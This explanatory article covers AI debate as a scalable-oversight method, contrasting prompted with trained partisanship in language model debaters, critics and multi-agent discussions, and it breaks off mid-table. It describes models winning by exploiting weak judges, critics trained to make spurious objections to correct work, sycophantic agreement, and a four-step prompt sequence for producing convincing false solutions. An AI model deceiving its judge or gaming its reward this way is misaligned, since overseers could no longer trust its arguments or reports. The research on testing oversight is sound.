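# Prompted and trained partisanship in language model debaters and critics

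## What is the difference between being told to take a side and being trained to?

AI debate is a family of methods in which language models argue about a question or a piece of work before a judge who would struggle to settle the matter alone. Researchers study it mainly as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. A model can argue for a side because it is instructed to or because its developers trained it with a reward for winning, and the two may produce different behaviour. Partisanship here means a model's tendency to keep arguing for one side, whatever it would conclude if asked neutrally.

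The idea of safety through opposed roles comes from politics. James Madison argued in his February 1788 essay *Federalist 51* that officials need both the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist one another. A developer who assigns one AI system to check another's work gives the checker the means. But if an instruction alone gives it nothing that works like a motive, the check may be weaker than it looks.

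### The players, and a story the judge cannot read

Two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge decides who is right. The judge is a person or a model, usually weaker than the debaters. Many experiments create this weakness by hiding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters argued over hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could read and the judge could not. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations marked as verbatim. The quotations revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

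*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate of this kind, about whether a family in a story is travelling together as missionaries who want to colonise new planets or to make money. If the true answer is money, a model assigned to defend the missionary answer can read the whole story, including the evidence against its answer. It can still quote a character's plan to have many babies and build a community, and call that a mission. The judge cannot check the story, but an opponent can, and can respond by quoting the grandfather on his hundred million dollars.

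A debate without the opponent is a consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline. One consultant argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from merely plausible ones, the method rewards sounding truthful. With humans in all the roles, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites later experiments, with both human and model judges, in which consultancy again did worse than debate.

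In other experiments, a proposer offers a solution, for example to a mathematics problem. A critic with no rival answer to defend examines the solution and either reports its faults or argues against it, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution.

### What an instruction changes and what training changes

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. It computes how probable each possible next piece is from its weights (the billions of numbers that earlier training fixed) and all the text so far. A prompt is part of that text, so the instruction to defend the missionaries shifts the probabilities for as long as it stays there. If the experimenter deletes it, the model is the same as before. A prompted role therefore draws on the model's existing abilities and inclinations, some of which may work against the role. The commercial models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads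 to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had all gone through RLHF, which the researchers believe leaves a propensity for honesty.

Training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes arguments, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make arguments like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody has to specify what a good argument looks like, which makes the method attractive but also dangerous, because the algorithm reinforces anything that raises the judge's score. That includes judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of a better case.

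Preference training works from pairs. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They took two speeches in defence of the same side of the same question and let a judge model's confidence show which had served that side better. Standard DPO then pushes up the quantity

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

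where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better speech, $y_l$ the worse one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. In words: make the better speech more likely than it used to be, relative to the worse one, without drifting too far from the original. The variant of Arnesen and colleagues also uses the size of the gap in the judge's confidence, so that a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

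The prompt $x$ is still in the formula and still names the side, so training does not replace the instruction. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which researchers tell each debater which side to argue and also train it by reinforcement learning on the judge's confidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a single set of weights to play both proposer and critic, with only the prompt indicating the model's role on a given turn. The comparison is therefore between an instruction alone and an instruction combined with training that rewarded the model for acting on it.

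Best-of-N sampling falls between prompting and training. The experimenter draws N outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Khan and colleagues drew up to 16 arguments and had another model pick the most persuasive. If a debater produces a winning trick once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts will include it about 15% of the time, so a good scorer can get it into the debate far more often than a single attempt would. Like training, this optimises for winning, but it leaves the weights unchanged. A trick that the model almost never produces is therefore still unlikely to appear, and selection on one question has no effect on the next.

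Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) nonetheless treats the method as a usable stand-in for training, partly because selecting among as few as ten samples sometimes produced judge exploitation. The paper also acknowledges that training may select for tricks that work on a judge whatever the question, which the method cannot detect. That seems a serious gap for anyone interested in partisanship, since a habitual partisan would need tricks that work on any question.

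### Debate as a way of training

The proposal behind most of this work concerned training from the start. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model plays both sides and improves against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, users can take an agent's opening answer without running the rest of the debate, because the debates during training have already shaped which answers the agents give.

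The case for rewarding debaters for winning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, so rewarding the winner rewards honesty. They present this as an empirical claim that may fail in a given setting.

Two features of the game in *AI safety via debate* matter for partisanship. The first is that a debater who changes their mind loses. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob answers Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The reward therefore discourages debaters from conceding, at least while they have any defence left. The second feature, which the paper stresses, is that no one is forced to lie. Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may choose the same answer.

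In the 2018 paper's own experiment, the agents could not choose whether to be honest. The experimenters made one agent honest and the other a liar, and both revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the judge had recognised 59.4% from random pixels. The reasoning was that if honesty beats every lie, an agent free to choose would learn to be honest. The paper also addresses the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing could teach it to deceive. Rewarding both agents for honesty would not help, it argues, because nobody has a prior definition of honesty on which to base the reward, and the agents could collude on consistent lies.

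Many later "debate" experiments trained no debaters. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, explains that the language models of the day were not good enough, so the paper's experiment used pixels. Once capable chat models existed, an instruction was enough to start a debate, and researchers could ask the narrower question of whether a judge who reads a debate answers more accurately. That question can be answered with transcripts from debaters who were only prompted. Khan and colleagues prompted their models and added best-of-N. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used prompted roles throughout and calls its results only a proxy for how debate would fare as a training method. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also studied a proposer and critic without training either. Cost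 is another reason, and Arcadia Alignment recommends best-of-N as a way to try out the rules of a debate before paying for reinforcement learning.

There were exceptions. A progress update from Anthropic (2023) describes a self-play reinforcement learning scheme, and Arnesen and colleagues, then Kenton and colleagues, ran their own training. But readers cannot assume from the phrase "debate with language models" that the models were ever rewarded for winning.

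### Four things that "partisan" can mean

Partisanship, in the plainest sense, means not conceding. A researcher can count the transcripts in which a debater or critic says that the other side is right or that its own is wrong. The researcher needs a rule for half-concessions, such as granting the opponent's main point but keeping the conclusion. The researcher also needs to split the count by whether the assigned side was correct, because conceding is honest when that side is wrong but a failure when it is right. In training by Kenton and colleagues, the critic conceded often at first and rarely by the end.

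A model can refuse to concede and still argue feebly, so force needs its own measure. The usual one is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the model's side. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, both Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues ran each question twice with the sides swapped and combined the results. They also converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a debater rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

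$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of the time. Calculating these ratings doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a high rating cannot show whether the debater had better arguments or had found a weakness in the judge.

Whether a model argues regardless of the truth is a separate question, and measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for the debates in which it defended the correct answer and another for those in which it defended the incorrect one. The gap between the ratings shows how much being right helps. The gap alone doesn't show whether the debater cares about the truth, because it may come from the story, which normally contains more quotable support for the correct answer. Critics can be measured more directly, by how often they attack correct work. An objection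 to correct work, made because objecting is rewarded, is a spurious critique.

Even then, the model may be mistaken rather than partisan. The definition of partisanship suggests a stricter test, which is to ask the model neutrally first and then see whether it argues against its own answer. In the example, a model is partisan if it answers "money" when asked neutrally and then argues through the last round that the family are missionaries. If it sincerely believes they are missionaries, it has only misread the text.

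Finally, a model may or may not stay partisan when circumstances change. Researchers can test this by changing the judge or the kind of question, giving an instruction that contradicts the training, or assigning no role at all, and then measuring again. Deleting the prompt trivially removes a prompted role, so a harder test is whether the role survives a long exchange in which the opponent keeps making good points. Removing the prompt is more informative for a trained role, because the changed weights remain. For example, researchers can ask the former defender of the missionaries an ordinary question about an ordinary book and check whether it still gives a one-sided answer.

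### The hired advocate and the standing opponent

Trained partisans also differ in what their training rewarded. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win from whichever side each prompt assigned. Every training pair compared two speeches for the same side, so the reward favoured the general skill of arguing an assigned side well. The debaters were roughly like a lawyer who may represent a landlord one week and a tenant the next.

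The critic in the work of Kenton and colleagues is given no answer to defend, but it is a standing opponent because its reward rises whenever the judge turns against the proposer's solution, whether or not the solution is right. An advocate has the true side about half the time, while a standing opponent has it only when the proposer is wrong, which happens less often as the proposer improves. At its best point in that study, the proposer gave the correct final answer to about 75% of unseen problems. On the problems it answered correctly, a critic that checked only final answers would have had nothing to report, but the reward still favoured objecting.

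The debater in the 2018 proposal is neither told nor trained to take a particular side. It picks its own answer and only then argues for it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* restored some of that freedom with "open" versions of debate and consultancy, in which the model chooses its side, but it did not train the model.

A model trained to advocate for an assigned side will probably carry less of that habit into other settings than a model trained always to oppose. Without an assigned side, the advocate has no position to defend, although it might still argue one-sidedly. The opponent always argued in the same direction during training, so it could learn to oppose with little prompting. This is less clear when the opponent shares weights with a proposer, because the same model is also rewarded for getting its own solutions accepted, and its role then has to come from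 the prompt.

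## Do models defend a position they are told to defend?

In early debate experiments, models often failed to defend the answer they were assigned, at least when it was wrong. Khan and colleagues, who ran their debates between November 2023 and January 2024, report that both debaters and consultants have a "self-defeating bias" and "will often concede when arguing for the incorrect answer".

A self-defeating argument is one in which a debater admits or hints that its assigned answer is wrong. The defender of the missionaries would admit it openly by writing that the story actually supports the money answer. On questions that need a worked solution, a debater might hint at it by slipping a subtle error into its working to reach the assigned answer and then acknowledging the error.

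Khan and colleagues describe concession as a frequent failure that was much more common on the incorrect side, but they give no overall rate. The closest figure they give is that rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an additional 3% of all questions.

### Why concessions make debate look better than it is

A debater assigned the wrong answer raises the judge's measured accuracy if it gives up. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 70% of debates when both sides argue in earnest. If the debater on the wrong side gives up in one debate out of five, and the judge gets all of those right, measured accuracy rises to 76% even though the judge is no better. If the debater gave up every time, accuracy would be 100%, but as Khan and colleagues point out, the method would be useless on questions where the model didn't know the answer.

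They ran into a version of this problem while writing their prompts. They tried giving the debater on the wrong side its own prompt, with tips on deception, and judge accuracy went up. They found that this was usually because the debater had admitted to defending the incorrect answer. After that, they gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. They also chose between prompts by Elo rating instead of judge accuracy, since a debater that gives up loses rating points.

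Most of their other remedies were small changes to wording and layout. They inserted a message into the conversation, written as if by the model, confirming which answer it would defend. This noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. They also gave debaters a private scratchpad for planning, and had consultants use it to restate their side and the importance of not conceding. Changes that worked on Claude models did not always work on GPT models, so the team tuned prompts on both at once.

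In one procedure, a second model criticised a debater's draft argument and the debater rewrote it. This made concessions more common, because the critic sometimes demanded evidence that a debater defending the wrong answer could not supply. The researchers then repeated the assigned answer in the request for a rewrite and told the debater that it could ignore criticism that would compromise its case. Claude 2.1 still occasionally refused on ethical grounds to rewrite an argument, so the researchers used the original draft in those cases.

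The choice of questions probably mattered more than any of this. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so either side had plenty to quote. For each question, Khan and colleagues used the "best distractor", the wrong answer that human readers had rated most tempting. Writing a persuasive case for the wrong answer was much harder on other datasets, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects). They tried to stop self-defeating arguments on those datasets by changing the prompt, but failed.

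### Building a mistake one step at a time

A student project for an AI safety course in spring 2024 had more success, on MMLU's abstract algebra questions. With ordinary debate prompts, GPT-4 undermined its own side by default, even when the instructions told it not to deviate from the assigned answer. The project replaced the single instruction with four prompts in sequence:

1. Answer the question as well as you can.
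2. Here is an incorrect answer. What mistakes could have led to it?
3. Pick one mistake and describe in detail what must have happened.
4. Write out the complete incorrect solution, as a confident student would.

Self-defeating arguments almost disappeared, but the project was small and the write-up gives no counts of them before or after the change. Results at this scale can be fragile. In the project's earlier attempt to run full debates, the GPT-3.5 judge's successes fell from seven out of eight to two out of eight when its instruction changed from "think about" to "think thoroughly through".

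The method is also hard to use in a real debate, because the second prompt tells the model that the answer is incorrect, so somebody has to know which side is wrong before the debate starts. If the experimenter used the same prompts for both sides, the defender of the correct answer would have to invent a mistake that leads to that answer. The method is useful for producing convincing false arguments to test a judge, but not for supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer yet.

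### Concession in conversations with people

Later experiments, in which models and humans tried to persuade human participants of assigned claims, provide counts of how often the models conceded. In one experiment, they conceded in none of 702 conversations. In three others, they conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where they had to argue for a falsehood. These experiments used the same claims as the first, so the choice of claims does not explain the difference. Both rates are low compared with "often", though a conversation with a participant is not a debate against an opponent who has the evidence.

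Some of the models may have conceded under pressure, but about a fifth of all concessions were already in a model's first message. In 14 of 119 cases, the model corrected a person who already agreed with the claim it was supposed to promote, although nobody had pushed it to do so.

The researchers also found conversations in which the persuader failed to argue for its assigned position. Models did this less often than humans, in 3.5% of conversations compared with 9.1%. The label for concessions covered only about 30% of the models' failures, so counting only concessions would miss many cases in which a model doesn't play its role.

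### Arguing against a measured belief

All these experiments assume that a model must lie to defend the wrong answer, although the model may sincerely believe that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) addressed this by measuring what each model would say before they assigned it a side. They used newer models than the 2024 studies: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, was the judge.

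The researchers began with 300 questions that had no agreed right answer. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, 200 from MoralChoice and 50 from MoCa, and the other 50 were contentious questions of opinion from the BeRDS dataset. In one scenario, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked each model every question five times, requiring a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which at least one of the four models changed its stance, which left 145.

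"Belief" here means a stance that a model gives consistently when asked neutrally. To measure the consistency, Carro and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of answers that take each of the two stances and $p_3$ is the share that takes neither. The value is 0 if all six answers agree and about 1.10 if they are spread evenly over the three categories. A single dissenting answer out of six gives 0.45. The averages ran from 0.0106 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.0207 for o3, so even o3's average is what one dissenting answer on roughly every twentieth question would produce. The models were very consistent, although Carro and colleagues themselves call their method of assessing beliefs relatively weak.

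#### Which side does a model choose?

Before each consultancy and each sequential debate (one in which the debaters speak in turn), the researchers told a model that its goal was to convince the judge and asked which stance it wanted to defend. They also gave it a description of the judge that was written to clash with the model's belief. For example, they would tell a model that had put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. In a separate condition, they asked the same question without describing the judge.

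When given no description of the judge, the models rarely departed from their beliefs. When given one, all four often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, where no opponent would challenge them, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

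Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, which seems only partly right, since the judge hadn't said anything and the prompt had told the model to win. A human debater given the same instruction could sensibly pick the side the audience already favoured. The result does show that these models will readily choose a position that contradicts their own neutral answer when the aim is to persuade. The side a model chooses is therefore a poor guide to what it would say if asked neutrally, unless it chooses without being told about the judge.

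#### Does belief make a model more persuasive?

Every pair of models then debated all 145 questions. In the simultaneous debates, where both sides write each round without seeing the other's new argument, each model argued both stances against each opponent. The judge had no persona and was told to be objective. Overall, o3 was the strongest debater, with an Elo rating of 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3.

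Carro and colleagues then split each model into two players, one for debates where it argued for its belief and one for debates where it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. Consultants also won more often when they argued for the side they believed, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

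However, the believed side may have been easier to defend. One scenario asks whether a court judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model that argues for taking the bribe is arguing against its belief, but it is also defending a position that almost any debate judge will reject. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't make the two sides equally easy to defend.

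The judge's behaviour strengthens this suspicion. Across repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, with different models on each side, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same stance 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions. If the judge mostly shares the debaters' moral views, then a debater defending its own view is usually defending the judge's view too. A better test would use questions on which two debaters hold opposite beliefs, and compare how well each does when defending the same side.

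#### Better arguments for the disbelieved side

The last experiment gives another reason to doubt that the models argued half-heartedly. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair were written by the same model about the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It preferred the arguments against belief for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). These arguments were also slightly more combative.

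The paper suggests that this may resemble human lying, which takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though it questions how far the comparison applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the handicap lay in the position rather than in the effort of defending it. This is probably right if the arguments against belief were better written and still lost more often, but that depends on trusting the ratings of a single model, GPT-5-chat, which may have had preferences of its own.

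These results also don't show that models have stopped making self-defeating arguments. The debaters were told in their prompts that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their stance, and Carro and colleagues report ratings and preferences but no count of concessions. A model may also have less reason to concede on questions without a right answer, because both sides usually have a reasonable case.

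### Assigned sides and chosen sides

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared arguing for an assigned side with arguing for a side the model chose, on questions that have right answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine tasks with 128 questions each, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images.

For the "open" version of consultancy, the researchers asked the model each question directly, then kept the existing transcripts in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. For open debate, they labelled as the protagonist whichever debater had argued for the model's own answer. The model therefore wrote the arguments in the open conditions under instruction, without being offered a choice of side. These arguments differ from the rest only in that the model would have given the same answer without being told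 to.

This selection removes most cases in which a model argues against what it thinks, so judges lose the help they get from a model's reluctance to lie. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so they were usually correct when the consultant was right and usually misled when it was wrong. In open debate, judges noticed the protagonist's mistakes much more often, but they were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right. Evidently, a model's sincere mistake can be very persuasive to a weak judge who hears no opposing argument.

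Models in the 2024 study answered a direct question that did not mention a judge, so the side they "chose" was their best answer. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the models chose a side while trying to win, and often chose one other than their best answer. If developers rewarded debaters for winning and let them choose a side freely, the debaters would also be choosing while trying to win.

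### Honesty, ability or a bad prompt?

Poor prompting explains some self-defeating arguments, since rewording the prompts reduced concessions on the story questions. But Khan and colleagues could not remove the problem on MMLU by rewording the prompts, so prompting may not be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the models could not build a good case for a false answer. A long story contains passages that support a wrong reading, but a short algebra problem offers no such evidence, so the debater has to invent a flaw that the judge will miss. This would explain why the best distractor helped Khan and colleagues. It may also have affected the 2024 comparison of assigned and chosen sides, which paired each correct answer with a random wrong option, presumably often a less plausible one. Every debater in that study had a higher Elo rating on the correct side, which could reflect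 a lack of good arguments for the wrong answer as easily as a reluctance to make them.

The algebra project suggests that inability isn't the full explanation, because GPT-4 could write a confident wrong solution when the prompts led it there step by step. But planning a specific mistake first also makes the writing easier, so GPT-4 may still have lacked the skill to do it under the ordinary prompt.

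Khan and colleagues also blame RLHF, which they say promotes honesty. They say it also moderately favours answers that look good to people, and these are often correct. Some of the best evidence for this explanation is that the debater conceded more when it was given deception tips. The tips gave it more help with its case, so it should have conceded less if its only problem was a lack of skill. Claude 2.1's refusals also support the RLHF explanation, as do the models that corrected people who already agreed with them.

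The algebra prompts also told GPT-4 that its answer was incorrect, yet it complied, perhaps because the student's solution was openly an exercise in writing a mistake, whereas a debater has to assert the false answer to a judge as true. If so, honesty training would discourage sincere-sounding false claims more than it discourages writing falsehoods in general. The project was too small to establish this, and it changed several things about the task at once.

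A cleaner test would use "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual training to be honest and harmless. Khan and colleagues expected such models to make better debaters on datasets like MMLU, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed repeating its experiments with them. If a helpful-only model of equal ability defended wrong answers without revealing that they were wrong, honesty training would be the likely reason other models fail to do so. If it still pointed out its own errors, the difficulty of the task would be the better explanation. Neither team ran that comparison. Khan and colleagues did fine-tune GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate, but the fine-tuned model could neither argue compellingly nor follow complicated prompts, so it couldn't show which explanation was right.

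## Do models told to disagree give way to one another?

In a multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but unlike in a debate before a judge, the models aren't assigned sides and none of them wins. An admission that would hurt a model's case before a judge may help the group, so agreement counts as a failure only when it is unwarranted.

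The usual instructions invite models to change their minds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, showed each model the others' solutions, offered them "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8 points. Seven groups also became less accurate on MMLU, but six became more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models had the worst result, falling from 40% to 28% on MMLU.

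Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that models changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one more often than the reverse. Models were most likely to make this change when no other model agreed with them. The researchers interpret this pattern as social influence. But being outnumbered is also evidence of being wrong, at least if the others are competent, so a model that based its answers only on the evidence would also switch more often when it was alone.

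### Counting harmful and helpful switches

A group's accuracy before and after discussion shows only the net effect of the switches. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, therefore count changes in each direction. In one of their examples, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 discussed 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| | Majority right after | Majority wrong after | Total |
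|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right before | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Majority wrong before | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

The harmful switching rate is the share of right majorities that discussion turned wrong, which is 6/152, or 3.9%. The helpful switching rate is the share of wrong majorities that it turned right, which is 5/48, or 10.4%. The helpful rate is more than twice the harmful one, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 76% to 75.5%, because the group had many more right answers to lose. If $a$ is the accuracy before discussion, $h$ the harmful rate and $g$ the helpful rate, then

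$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)\,g-a\,h$$

This group would break even only if its helpful rate were $a/(1-a)$ times its harmful rate, or about 3.2 times. The better a group is at the start, the more selective its members must be about when they give way.

How often models change their answers doesn't reliably show how much harm the changes do. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but groups of Llama models lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, while groups of Sonnet models lost only 2.2%.

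### Measuring unwarranted agreement

A model that switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one may have made an honest mistake. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between models as excessive agreement, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match another debater's incorrect one, and a sycophantic judge endorses a polished or confident answer without assessing it. This definition depends on why the model agreed, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers use three indirect measures.

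They sort each round of a discussion into four states. In positive agreement ($PA$), everyone is right, and in negative agreement ($NA$) everyone agrees on a wrong answer. In positive disagreement ($PD$), the models disagree and at least one is right, while in negative disagreement ($ND$) they disagree and all are wrong. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of discussions that start in positive disagreement and don't end with everyone right:

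$$\text{DCR}=\frac{|(NA_{\text{final}}\cup ND_{\text{final}}\cup PD_{\text{final}})\cap PD_0|}{|PD_0|}$$

Two models that never change their positions remain in positive disagreement, so they score 100%, the worst possible result, even though neither has agreed to anything. A pair of Llama 3.3-70B models scored 86% on CommonsenseQA, but it's unclear from that figure alone whether they gave in too easily or held out too long.

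The negative agreement rate avoids this problem. It counts how often a discussion with at least one right answer in round $r$ has none in the next round:

$$\text{NAR}=\frac{|(NA_{r+1}\cup ND_{r+1})\cap PD_r|}{|PD_r|}$$

Yao and colleagues describe it as a measure of individual models, but its formula uses the state of the whole group. Two models that both kept their positions would score zero.

For the third measure, the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the discussion and rates from 0 to 100 how far a model merely echoes the others. The score for model $a$ averages these ratings over $R$ rounds and $N$ other models:

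$$\text{SS}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}b(E_{a,r+1},E_{n,r})$$

Here $E_{n,r}$ is what model $n$ wrote in round $r$, and $b$ is the rating of how blindly model $a$ followed it in the next round. On CommonsenseQA, the score and the negative agreement rate correlated at 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that models lose right answers mainly through superficial agreement. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5-mini's instructions list changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy, so a model that switches to another's wrong answer is likely to score badly on both measures.

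### Telling models to please or to resist

Yao and colleagues also tried to control agreeableness with eight system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation). The level 1 "troublemaker" prompt instructs the model to be accurate and honest "even if it means disagreeing". The emphasis then shifts gradually from accuracy to support, up to the level 8 "peacemaker" prompt, which describes the model as sycophantic and makes pleasing the others its primary goal.

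The troublemaker's prompt never instructs it to oppose anyone, only to avoid changing its views to please others. The experiment therefore compares models told to be sycophantic with models told to be honest, and provides little evidence about models told to be partisan.

Even so, the prompts changed accuracy on CommonsenseQA by no more than about two points. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% with no special prompt and between 82.0% and 83.9% across 45 combinations of levels, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. A Qwen and a Llama model scored 81.0% with no special prompt and between 79.0% and 82.1% across 81 combinations, with the highest score when both were troublemakers. The differences were larger on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for a Llama and a Qwen model were 5.9 points apart.

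I would not put much weight on Yao and colleagues' recommendation to mix peacemakers with troublemakers. One peacemaker among troublemakers did produce the best result for a group of three on CommonsenseQA, but the best Qwen and Llama pair on the same test contained no peacemaker, and picking the best of dozens of combinations tends to exaggerate small differences. The results for pairs on CommonsenseQA suggest only that telling both models to please each other lowers the score by a point or two, while telling them to resist raises it by about a point at most.

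Political scientists have found that survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when they can earn money for being correct. Wynn and colleagues therefore tried a different instruction, telling each model that it would receive a payoff for every correct answer and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the number of switches from correct to incorrect answers, which rose in many cases.

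The failure of the promised payoff is a little hard to interpret. If a model switched to be agreeable, the promise should have helped it hold its position. But if another model's bad argument had convinced it, switching would have seemed the best way to earn the payoff. The payoff was also only described in the prompt, not used in training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with an actual reward, it conceded less.

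*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) came closest to telling models to disagree. Groups of two or three newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. Before each turn, Qian told the speaker to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and stress-test the other's position. Each speaker also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering.

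The instruction strongly affected what the models said. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But when two copies of the same model talked to each other, 71% of the hostile replies still leaned towards agreement and only 12% towards disagreement. Pairs from different model families leaned towards disagreement in 44% of hostile replies. In every type of group, a model's first and last answers chose the same option in more than 90% of comparisons.

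A hostile instruction made models sound more critical but didn't make them oppose each other consistently, and the criticism seldom changed a model's position. Some of the agreement probably reflected shared opinions, since copies of a model are likely to have the same ones. Qian's experiment can separate a model's stated agreement from the answer it chooses, but it can't show which agreement was unwarranted because opinion questions have no answer key.

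### Would the models have switched anyway?

Wynn and colleagues compared answers before and after discussion, so their results don't show whether the other models caused the switches or whether a request to reconsider might have been enough. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions where their first answers differed. Each copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

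The models changed 37% of their answers when working alone, 47% when they could see the others' answers, and 51% when they could also see the others' reasoning. The copies had already disagreed on these questions, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary set. But most of the switching clearly didn't depend on seeing a peer's answer. The wording of the request also mattered. In a separate test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7% of answers, compared with 8.8% for a neutral request to answer again.

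Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a further control. They ran groups of ten copies of a small model for three rounds. In the self-correction condition, each copy received the same kind of revision prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing from the others. In the "noise" condition, it received reasoning about unrelated problems. This made the prompt long and gave it the form of a discussion, without offering any opinion on the question. The researchers used difficult mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), with these results:

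| Model and test | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
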